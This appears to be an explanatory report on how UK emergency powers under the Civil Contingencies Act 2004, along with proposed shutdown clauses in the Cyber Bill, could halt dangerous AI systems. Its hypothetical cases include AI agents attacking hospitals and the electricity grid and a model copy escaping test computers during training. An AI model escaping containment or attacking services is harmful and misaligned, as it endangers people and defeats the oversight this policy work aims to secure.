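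The Government told MPs in 2004 that the Home Secretary would normally take the lead. In an AI emergency, the Secretary of State for technology could also sign the regulations, but the Minister for AI could not, because that is a junior post. Two government whips could sign them, because several whips are also Commissioners of the Treasury. Whips organise their party's votes in Parliament, and the Liberal Democrat Richard Allan found their Treasury titles in the list of ministers. The Conservative Patrick Mercer objected that emergency powers should not pass to "a bunch of Whips" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 19*, 2004), but Parliament left them in.

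### Consulting Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

Before making regulations that cover the whole UK, as they should in the attack case, a senior minister must under section 29 consult the Scottish Ministers, the First Minister and deputy First Minister of Northern Ireland, and the National Assembly for Wales. The Assembly is now the Senedd, and in practice the minister would presumably telephone the Welsh Government.

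The UK Government does not need the consent of those it consults, because emergency powers belong to it. A senior minister can also skip consultation if they think this necessary "by reason of urgency", and under section 29(4) a failure to consult does not make the regulations invalid. This rule is useful when there is nobody to consult, as in Northern Ireland, where there was no First Minister for two years from February 2022.

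Ministers would be unwise to rely on the exception to consulting the devolved governments for more than a few hours. Police in Edinburgh or Cardiff might have to enter a data centre, and hospitals there might lose access to computers in the shutdown. A ten-minute call before the King approves the regulations would cause little delay, and the devolved governments may know of local users whom UK ministers have missed.

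### From signature to a vote

Regulations can take effect as soon as the King or a minister makes them. A senior minister must then "lay" them before Parliament, which means formally delivering a copy to each House, as soon as is reasonably practicable. If they take effect before they are laid, the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 requires ministers to notify the Speakers of both Houses at once and explain why the regulations were not laid first.

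The seven-day period in section 27 runs from the date of laying, and the 30-day period in section 26 runs from the date of making. Both periods include their first day, weekends and holidays. The table applies these rules to the attack case, with Parliament sitting.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | AI agents attack hospitals and the electricity grid. Ministers call the devolved governments, the King makes the regulations, and the ban takes effect that evening. |
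| 2 March | A minister lays the regulations before both Houses, so this is the first of the seven days. |
| 4 March | MPs and peers debate the regulations, and may approve or amend them. |
| 8 March | The regulations lapse at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved them. |
| 30 March | The regulations lapse at the end of the day even if both Houses have approved them. |

If the minister laid the regulations on 4 March instead, Parliament would have until 10 March to approve them, but they would still end on 30 March. A government might therefore be tempted to lay them late to postpone a difficult vote. The Act sets no fixed deadline for laying them, but it is hard to think of a good reason to take more than a day or so to lay regulations that are already in force.

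Both Houses must approve the regulations. The Commons can eventually pass most Bills without the Lords' consent, but it cannot approve emergency regulations alone. Either House can therefore end them on 8 March by voting against them or by not voting. Once both Houses have approved the regulations, both must pass a resolution to end them early.

Losing a vote would not end the regulations immediately. If MPs rejected them on 4 March, the ban on running the agents would still apply until the end of 8 March unless ministers withdrew it or both Houses resolved to end it sooner. That would give hospitals and data centres a few days to prepare.

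Ministers can also revoke the regulations themselves. Allan wanted the Act to say so, but Douglas Alexander, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that under the Interpretation Act 1978 a power to make regulations already implies a power to revoke them, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004). If technicians had removed every copy of the agents by 6 March, ministers should revoke the ban then, because it would no longer be necessary or proportionate. Ministers ended the emergency regulations for the 1970 electricity strike after five days.

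### What Parliament could change

Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations, but section 27(3) lets the two Houses amend emergency regulations if they agree on the wording. Unless they choose another time, the change takes effect the day after the second House votes for it. In the attack case, Parliament might add an exemption for software that reads brain scans, or require officials to publish the list of systems they had banned. But a hastily written exemption might be badly worded and let the agents keep running.

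How much MPs could do would depend on how long they had to debate the regulations. The Commons normally allows 90 minutes. Oliver Heald, a Conservative, moved an amendment to lift that limit, and passed on a colleague's worry that the Government could table its own amendment first and use up the time debating it. Alexander accepted that 90 minutes was unlikely to be enough and promised "appropriate time", but would not write that promise into the Bill (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004)).

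Secret evidence would be a bigger obstacle than time, because most MPs and peers would have to vote without seeing it. Mercer proposed that a cross-party committee of Privy Counsellors check emergency regulations before they took effect, if there was time. Alexander rejected this and cited the existing practice of briefing opposition leaders in confidence. Such briefings would be better than nothing in the training case, where the argument depends entirely on test results that the public might not see. But other members would still have little evidence to judge by, and the leaders could not explain their reasons.

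### If Parliament is away

Section 28 covers holidays and other breaks. If either House is not due to meet within five days of the regulations being made, counting that day, its Speaker must arrange for it to meet within that period. If Parliament is between sessions, the King must summon it. In the attack case, the last day for either House to return would be 5 March, three days before the approval deadline.

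The five-day limit comes from the Emergency Powers Act 1920. Mercer suggested 48 hours and Alexander agreed to consider it (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 27* (2004)), but the Act kept five days. Baroness Scotland, for the Government, expected ministers to recall Parliament as soon as possible and defended the limit as "a little leeway" in case an emergency began during the summer holiday.

The recall rule can make Parliament consider regulations much sooner. Ministers made and laid the first lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament rose for Easter, and MPs did not debate them until May. Under Part 2, both Houses would have had to meet by 30 March and approve the regulations by 1 April.

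An AI attack might disrupt Parliament. Peers discussed disruption to Parliament in October 2004, although they were thinking of epidemics and bombs. Baroness Scotland said emergency regulations could let Parliament meet by video, or even in a field in Gloucestershire. After a cyber-attack, meeting in person would usually be easier than meeting online, because MPs can debate and vote without computers.

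She added that if members could not gather in time, ministers could let the regulations lapse after seven days and make another set, "until sufficient people were capable of being brought together". Section 27 does not prevent this. In theory, a government could also ignore a hostile vote by making new regulations every week. But the minister would have to persuade a court that the new regulations were still appropriate and proportionate after the elected House had rejected the same measures.

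### If there is no Parliament

Section 28 does not cover the dissolution of Parliament before a general election, when there are no MPs to recall. Baroness Scotland told peers that ministers could then make regulations but could not lay them, so the seven-day period would not begin until the new Parliament met (Hansard). The regulations would still lapse after 30 days.

The 2024 election shows how long ministers could govern in this way. Parliament dissolved on 30 May and the new one met on 9 July. Regulations made on 31 May would have lasted until 29 June without any vote. Ministers could have replaced them with a second set and laid it on 9 July, giving the new Parliament until 15 July to approve it. But by custom a new Parliament does little except swear in its members until the King's Speech, which was on 17 July. Unless both Houses had broken with that custom, an AI halt could have lasted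 46 days without a vote.

Other emergency laws provide for times when Parliament is dissolved. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, in the text published by Better Regulation, the Home Secretary can temporarily extend the maximum detention of suspects from 14 to 28 days if Parliament has dissolved, or if a new one has met but has not yet had its first King's Speech. The 2004 Act could have included a similar rule, perhaps with a shorter time limit on regulations made during an election. As the Act stands, only the courts and the wish to be re-elected would restrain ministers during an election.

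### Renewal

Section 26(2) allows ministers to make new regulations after the old ones lapse, and the Act sets no limit on how many times they can do this. Although people call this renewal, nothing carries over automatically. Each new set needs a new written statement and must pass the triple lock on the facts at the time. Ministers must also consult again, lay the regulations again and win two more votes.

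A halt lasting a year would take thirteen sets of regulations and 26 votes, because twelve sets of 30 days would fall five days short. It might take more, because ministers would want each new set ready before the old one ended. A gap of even a few hours would let a company copy its model's weights to a server abroad. Ready Scotland confirms that ministers can renew at any point during the 30 days. But the new period runs from the day they make the regulations, even if the ban starts later. If they made a second set on 26 March to take over at midnight on 30 March, it would expire on 24 April, and they would lose five days of cover. With that margin every time, a year would take fifteen sets.

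Heald proposed a limit of 90 days, after which ministers would have to bring in a Bill. "This is about soldiers at the end of the street," he told the committee. Alexander said any limit would be arbitrary, because an emergency might last a few days beyond it. The committee rejected the proposal by nine votes to seven. Baroness Buscombe, another Conservative, tried again in the Lords. Baroness Scotland gave a better reason for refusing. She said that if a second emergency began during the first, and ministers used similar regulations for both, it would be unclear when the 90 days had started. The same question would arise if AI agents came back in altered form after a shutdown.

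### Monthly renewal under the 1920 Act

The nearest precedent for renewal is the *Emergency Powers Act 1920*, which governments used only to deal with the effects of strikes and other industrial action. Under the Act, the monarch had to proclaim a state of emergency, which lasted no more than a month, before making regulations.

The best-documented series began in the winter of 1973–74, when disputes in the coal and electricity industries threatened power supplies. Robert Carr, the Home Secretary, announced the first proclamation and regulations on 13 November (Hansard (1973)). New proclamations for the same emergency followed on 12 December, 9 January and 7 February, each shortly before the previous one expired.

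The rule that Parliament must approve every new set of regulations was probably less of a change than ministers suggested in 2004. Alexander and Baroness Scotland both said that the 1920 Act had let governments keep regulations going by monthly proclamation, without going back to Parliament for approval. But the practice in 1973–74 was different. Carr told MPs that the January regulations would expire with the January proclamation, and he laid new ones (Hansard (1974)). The Commons voted on the November and February regulations, and the Lords on the January ones. The bigger change was that ministers must now show that each set is necessary and proportionate, which the 1920 Act did not require.

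How much the monthly votes achieved is debatable. Statewatch's *The origins of emergency powers acts in the UK*, a hostile history, calls parliamentary approval "a mere formality in practice", and some of the record supports this. On 10 January 1974 the Lords agreed to extend the regulations as their last business before adjourning, with no recorded division (Hansard (1974)). The Commons had held a long debate in November, but mostly on the state of emergency. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 15 November 1973* (1973) lists about 46,000 words on that and 2,000 on the regulations.

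Renewal did make ministers reconsider what they needed. In January Carr dropped the rules on fuel, electricity and gas because Parliament had passed the Fuel and Electricity (Control) Act 1973. He also revised the rule on sabotage (Hansard (1974)). An AI halt could follow the same pattern. The first regulations would cover everything urgent, Parliament would legislate for whatever was likely to last, and the next regulations would omit what the new Act covered.

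The Commons approved the February set on 8 February, the day Parliament dissolved, so it covered most of the election campaign. Roy Jenkins, for Labour, accused the Government of leaving the country with "a state of emergency and without a Parliament". Another MP complained that an order ending television broadcasts early to save electricity amounted to censorship during an election. A government that shut down a popular chatbot in the weeks before a vote would also be accused of censorship, probably with more force.

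### A training run that stays dangerous

Suppose ministers halt a company's training run on 1 March, after a saved copy of the model has escaped from a test computer. The first set of regulations rests on fresh evidence and an obvious need for speed. By 30 March, when those regulations lapse, the model has not changed and could escape just as easily if the company ran it in the same way. Three consecutive sets would keep the restrictions in place until 29 May.

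Ministers would have to justify the second set of regulations with what they had learned since making the first. If government scientists had spent March testing the model under supervision, and it had also broken out of better-secured computers, the case for renewal would be stronger than the original case. If the company had moved the model to computers the model could not escape, ministers would have to allow training to resume there. Renewal would be hardest to defend if nobody had run any tests. A judge would ask what ministers had done with the month, and might conclude that they had used emergency powers to avoid a decision.

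Urgency is the more difficult condition. Read literally, section 21(4) is satisfied every time the ban is renewed, because the old ban is about to expire and a new one is urgently needed. The company would reply that ministers had created the deadline by taking no other action. That reply is fairly weak after 30 days, since drafting a workable Bill on AI training might take that long, but it is strong after 90 days. Alexander said that if an emergency was clearly going to continue for a substantial time, the Government could replace the regulations with an Act "whenever possible".

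Professor King reached a similar view about the pandemic, saying in evidence published by UK Parliament that it would have been "even more untenable" to renew the Scottish and Northern Irish coronavirus powers every month under the 2004 Act. A halt to one company's training of one model would be far simpler than those powers, so monthly renewal would be possible. But the company could not plan around a ban that might end in three weeks or last a year. It would have to decide whether to keep paying for idle chips, and its engineers might take jobs in other countries.

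Two sets of regulations therefore seem a realistic maximum for halting a single training run, and a Bill would need to be in Parliament before the second set lapses. Repeated renewal would also make the regulations easier to challenge in court. A court might treat a dispute about one expired set as academic, but would be less likely to if ministers had just made another set with the same ban.

### What survives when the regulations end

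The ban ends when the regulations lapse. From 31 March the company could restart its training or run the sealed copy, unless another law prevented it. Officials would lose their powers to give orders and enter buildings, and anyone holding a requisitioned data centre would have to return it. A court order that depended only on the regulations would no longer have a basis.

Section 26(2) protects "anything done" under the regulations before they lapsed. Alexander gave convictions, compensation payments and appeals as examples. In the attack case, a data-centre operator that cut off its customers on 1 March, on an official's orders, would keep its legal protection for doing so, but would not be protected if it refused to reconnect them in April. Prosecutors could probably still charge someone who disobeyed an order in March, because the Interpretation Act 1978 preserves liability for offences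 under temporary laws that have expired.

If officers had seized a copy of the agents as evidence, the seizure would remain lawful, but it is less clear that they could keep the copy after 30 March. Before the regulations expire, police should therefore get an ordinary search warrant or court order for anything they need for a trial.

Allan worried that the words "anything done" might also block claims for compensation. He thought owners should be able to claim if officials destroyed their property and Parliament then refused to approve the regulations. Alexander answered that the right to go to court comes from public law and not from the regulations, so it continues after they lapse. If officials deleted a company's model on 1 March and the regulations lapsed on 8 March, the company could still sue.

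The position is different if a court finds that ministers had no power to make the regulations. Baroness Scotland told peers that the courts could then deal with whatever had followed from the unlawful act. An operator that had obeyed the ban in good faith might have no legal protection for breaking its contracts with customers. Judges in England and Wales can delay a quashing order and limit its retrospective effect, which would let them protect such an operator while still striking down the ban.

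In November 2004 the Government promised a published review within a year of any emergency regulations ending, with a debate in both Houses (Hansard (2004)). According to the Secretariat's guide, a senior Privy Counsellor would conduct the review. Peers had wanted the review written into the Act but accepted the promise, which does not legally bind later governments. If ministers kept it, the review of a halt that ended on 30 March would be due by 30 March the following year.

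## The 2026 argument over a separate power to shut down AI

In 2026 MPs and peers proposed a standing power for ministers to shut down dangerous AI systems and the data centres that run them. The Government opposed it and Parliament did not adopt it. Part 2 of the Act already lets ministers order much of what the proposers wanted, at least during an attack. The best reason for a separate power is that ministers cannot use Part 2 to make companies prepare for a shutdown beforehand.

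The proposals were amendments to the Cyber Bill, which updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations require the main suppliers of energy, transport, drinking water, health care and digital infrastructure to protect their computer systems. The Bill would extend the rules to large data centres and IT support firms, and require companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours.

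### New clause 12

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who wrote the Commons proposal, argued for it on 2 June in a debate on preparing for national emergencies, saying that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He wanted a last-resort power against AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, which ministers could use before any harm occurred if there was enough evidence that it would.

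Sobel had asked about turning AI off, but James Frith, the Cabinet Office minister, replied by talking about "AI sovereignty", which he defined as resilient access to key AI capabilities (Parallel Parliament).

Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment that Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had tabled as new clause 12. Seven were Labour, two were Conservatives, one was from Plaid Cymru and one was an independent. Under the clause, ministers could order a shutdown if they had reasonable grounds to believe three things:

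- there was a security or operational failure in a computer network of the kind the Bill protects
- an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed" had caused the failure or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting on its own
- the failure posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

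The order could cover the AI system alone or the whole data centre.

This wording is narrower than Sobel's speech. It requires an existing failure in a network, so evidence that one is coming is not enough. The clause also doesn't cover a model still in training, because a system counts as "used or deployed" only once many people in the UK or essential services can use it. Ministers probably could not use the clause to halt training even after the model had broken out of a test computer. Part 2 has no such restriction, so it would be the better tool for the danger that Sobel seems to worry about most.

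Most of the clause deals with preparation. Ministers would have to make rules requiring data centres that train or run AI to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting.

Breaking these rules would be an offence. If ministers reasonably believed that somebody was committing it or was about to, the regulations could let them close the premises or turn off the systems. The clause would therefore give ministers indirect power over training, because they could close a training site whose operator refused to install the equipment, even without an emergency.

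Ministers would have to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. They would also have to report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI. A company whose premises or systems ministers had shut down could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements or order compensation.

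### The Commons debate on 16 June

The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons debated new clause 12 together with more than a dozen others. MPs voted on only three proposals that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). These would have required a strategy on dependence on foreign technology, set up a register of hostile states and restricted information-sharing with countries that do not guarantee fair trials. The Government defeated each by at least 84 votes. Sobel's clause did not go to a vote, and the Bill also passed its third reading without a vote.

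The clause would almost certainly have lost. But MPs did not vote on it, so the Commons gave no clear verdict on a shutdown power in June, and the clause's list of sponsors is the best evidence of its support there.

Some of the same MPs worried that the wrong people could control off switches. The chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Sir Iain Duncan Smith made a similar point about Chinese-made devices in the energy industry. Their examples also apply to Sobel's clause, though neither was arguing against him. A remote switch for British data centres would be an obvious target for a hostile state.

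This is a serious objection to some designs, but the clause would not require a switch that ministers could operate from London. An operator could comply by enabling its own engineers to isolate each customer's machines and acting only on orders it could verify. That would be slower than a remote switch but much safer.

### The Lords amendment and the proposed ban on superintelligence

By early September peers were also calling for a shutdown power. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, described it as covering powerful AI systems used in the UK. Lord Clement-Jones's amendment had a similar purpose to Sobel's clause, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in, which gave supporters of the idea a concrete example that MPs did not have in June.

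ITPro said the peers wanted "emergency powers", which is also the title of Part 2. The Cabinet Office reportedly replied that the UK could not turn AI off by itself, though it could have replied that ministers already had such powers. Parliament did not adopt the amendment.

Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK would make the work itself illegal, so nobody would have to prove that a particular training run was about to cause an emergency. It would therefore be better suited than new clause 12 to halting training. But backbenchers' bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time, and this Government has chosen to test advanced models rather than ban them.

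### New clause 12 compared with Part 2

| | Part 2 of the Act | New clause 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Serious damage threatened to human welfare or the environment in at least a region, or to UK security by war or terrorism | An AI system in a data centre contributes to a network failure that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Speed | Hours, mostly to draft the regulations | Probably minutes, but only after ministers have made standing regulations |
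| Duration | Up to 30 days, then new regulations | No fixed limit |
| Preparation | None before an emergency | Equipment, secure channels and exercises |
| Penalties | Three months in prison and a level 5 fine | An offence of failing to prepare, with no maximum stated; closure of premises |
| Scrutiny | Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them | A report within seven days and a debate, but no vote |

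The two triggers overlap only partly. If somebody used a chatbot to make and release a pathogen, Part 2 would apply because people would fall ill, but new clause 12 would not, because no network would have failed. If AI agents crippled an intelligence agency's computers, new clause 12 could apply, but Part 2 might not unless the attack was an act of war or terrorism, because the agency's work is not on the Act's list of harms to human welfare.

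Even after the Bill became law, ministers would also have had to make regulations before they had the power. That would have meant writing them, probably consulting on them and getting Parliament's approval. The clause said only that regulations "may" confer the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them. Once the regulations existed, ministers could have issued an order faster than under Part 2 because they would not have needed to write new law during the attack.

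Both schemes have a seven-day rule, but emergency regulations lapse if the two Houses do nothing, while a shutdown under new clause 12 would continue. It would continue even if they debated it and disapproved. Ministers could therefore keep a data centre closed for a year without winning a vote, whereas under Part 2 they would need to win 26. The clause would partly make up for this by letting the High Court order compensation and change the terms of a closure, which goes further than ordinary judicial review.

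The drafting has two weaknesses that a later version could easily fix. The offence covers only the failure to prepare, so ignoring the shutdown order would not be a crime unless the regulations made it one. The right to apply to the High Court depends on ministers using their powers to close premises or turn off systems, so a company that obeyed an order voluntarily might have only judicial review.

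### Why the Act cannot make companies prepare

Ministers could use emergency regulations to order a data centre to install shutdown equipment during an attack, but the order would come too late to be much use. They could not give it a year earlier because there would be no emergency.

The Cabinet Office also discourages planning around Part 2. Its call for views on the Act says that planning at any level "should not assume that emergency powers will be made available". This is sensible advice for a council preparing for floods, which can open rest centres and fill sandbags without new law. But an AI shutdown needs planning in advance, because it works only if the person who receives the order knows how to carry it out.

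In the attack case, a secure channel would let the engineer on duty confirm that an order was genuine, an up-to-date list would show which customers depended on the machines the agents were using, and an earlier exercise would have shown whether the disconnection worked as expected. Practice might let an operator finish in minutes rather than spend hours looking for the right machines.

Sobel was therefore wrong to suggest that ministers have no legal means to shut down a data centre, but right about the practical problem. Emergency regulations would let an official order a shutdown, but they could not give the operator equipment or practice it lacked.

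Part 1 of the Act could supply some of the missing preparation. Ministers can add organisations to its lists of responders if Parliament approves, and have already added the Met Office and the Coal Authority, as Dame Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, told peers in July. If they added large data-centre operators as Category 2 responders, the operators would have to co-operate and share information with the emergency services and the NHS, but would not have to install any equipment. Officials could use that information to list the hospital systems that run in each data centre, which they would need to know before a shutdown.

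Ministers could also ask companies to prepare voluntarily. Most large operators would probably agree to a contact number and an annual exercise, since both are cheap. They would be less likely to rebuild their networks to isolate one customer quickly, unless the law required competitors to do the same.

### National security directions in the Cyber Bill

Part 4 of the Bill contains its own emergency power, which would let ministers give directions to regulators and to companies that the Bill regulates. The minister introducing the Bill in the Lords told peers that the existing regulations gave the Government no emergency power to respond to a cyber incident that threatened national security. The minister called the directions "last-resort levers" and gave the examples of telling a sector to follow new guidance in a crisis and requiring a company to remove an intruder from its network (Westminster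 Brief).

The minister justified the power by saying that in exceptional cases "even secondary legislation is too slow". Emergency regulations under Part 2 are secondary legislation, so the argument would apply to them too, although the minister did not mention them. The argument is fair for the first hour of an attack, when officials would still be drafting the regulations.

In August, the Government proposed widening Part 4 through amendments printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). These would let ministers direct companies that the Bill does not otherwise regulate, if those companies carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. A separate "vendor-related" direction could stop a company from using another firm's products, or make it remove or disable them, wherever in the world that firm is based. Ministers would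 have to consider the direction necessary and proportionate, but would not have to show there was an emergency.

Part 4 would help in some of the three hypothetical cases:

- In the *attack case*, ministers could direct the data-centre operator to cut off the agents if they considered that the attack threatened national security. This would probably be faster than making emergency regulations.
- In the *training case*, they could direct the operator of the building, but perhaps not the developer. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the digital services the Bill regulates include generative AI models.
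- In the *foreign-model case*, a vendor-related direction could stop British water companies and hospitals from using the model. It would not bind the people who were using it to attack them.

The August amendments would also let ministers forbid a company to reveal that it had received a direction, if secrecy was necessary and proportionate for national security. They require a vendor-related direction to state when it starts, but not when it ends. Fines are far higher than under Part 2, up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the Bill as introduced. Part 4 therefore lets ministers act faster and enforce more strongly than emergency regulations do, but with much less control by Parliament. That weaker control would be a good reason to prefer Part 2 for any halt lasting more than a few days.

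The Earl of Effingham, for the Conservatives, complained at second reading that AI did not appear to feature in the Bill at all. A direction under Part 4 can deal with a dangerous intruder whether it is a person or a program, so this matters less for that Part than it may seem. But the Bill was not written for cases where a company's own model is the danger.

### The Government's AI clause of 19 October

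On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, told Parliament that the Government was considering how the Bill could better protect essential services against AI-driven attacks and loss of control. He mentioned finding ways to identify and report near misses and learn from AI incidents. A week later the Government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper, its purpose is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and a consultation will follow.

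MPs had discussed a more modest version in June. An amendment in the same group as new clause 12 would have required the national cyber incident team to send technical information to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours if machine learning played a material part in an incident.

Smith objects to the October clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies. Neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes any power to order a shutdown. An inspection could still make Part 2 easier to use in the training case by giving ministers evidence about the model before the emergency began. It could also show that the fears were unfounded.

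On 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee warned that the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needed. The committee also said that the Government's legislative programme was "not keeping pace" with the problems it had found, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. On 28 November Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the Bill as going through Parliament, so it was very close to becoming law but apparently had not yet done so.

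### Official statements on whether Part 2 covers AI

No minister, official or parliamentary committee appears to have said publicly whether Part 2 would cover an AI incident. The closest statement is a written answer by Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, in October 2025. Asked whether the Act was adequate for responding to cyber-attacks, he called it "deliberately broad ranging" and repeated its definition of an emergency (Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025)). He did not mention AI or Part 2, or suggest that cyber-attacks fell outside the Act. His point that the definition covers any emergency threatening serious damage applies equally to an attack by AI agents.

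The Lords National Resilience Committee questioned Dame Angela Eagle and Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, on 16 July. Baroness Northover asked how the Government was responding to cyber risks that AI had made worse. Eagle talked about basic security in companies and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). When the discussion turned to emergency powers, she said she hoped they would remain unused, and nobody linked them to AI.

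This silence has no legal effect, because a court would interpret the Act for itself, but it makes the political argument harder to follow. If ministers think Part 2 covers an attack by AI agents, they could say so, and Sobel's case would then be about preparation and speed. If they think it does not, Parliament should know before an emergency. A written question specifically about Part 2 and AI would be an easy way to find out, although ministers might answer only that it would depend on the circumstances.

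### Plans for incidents and the 2027 review

The Government's plans for incidents involving AI agents were "first steps" in October, according to Narayan's statement. Ministers were developing them with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the culture department. The aim is for government to establish quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risk and support the people affected. The statement does not name a legal power for containing an incident if a company refuses to help.

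Officials could fill part of that gap without new legislation. The Act doesn't stop them from drafting emergency regulations in advance, with blanks for the system, the place and the company. They could also decide which existing powers to try first and settle doubts about what those powers cover. Ministers would still have to check that the draft fitted the facts on the day, but preparing now might save a few hours during an attack.

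The review of the Act due in 2027 could lead to changes to Part 2, though any change to the Act would need another Act of Parliament. The call for views ran from 14 July to 4 October 2026. It asked about the triple lock and about how appropriate the provisions are for using emergency powers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and it invited other comments on Part 2 in up to 250 words. None of these questions mentions AI. The call for views separately asked whether the Act should cover more operators of critical national infrastructure, which now includes data centres. The Cabinet Office promised to respond by 27 December, twelve weeks after the closing date.

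Hargreaves told the Lords committee in July that officials were looking at whether government should be able to step in when a business is doing something that might lead to an emergency, though he said the review was not about "ripping up the primary legislation". He said a company can make a decision that is rational for itself and leave others to bear the consequences, as with pollution. He did not mention AI, and the work was only exploratory. Such a power would still suit the training case better than Part 2 does, because ministers could act on a risk without having to argue that an emergency had already begun.
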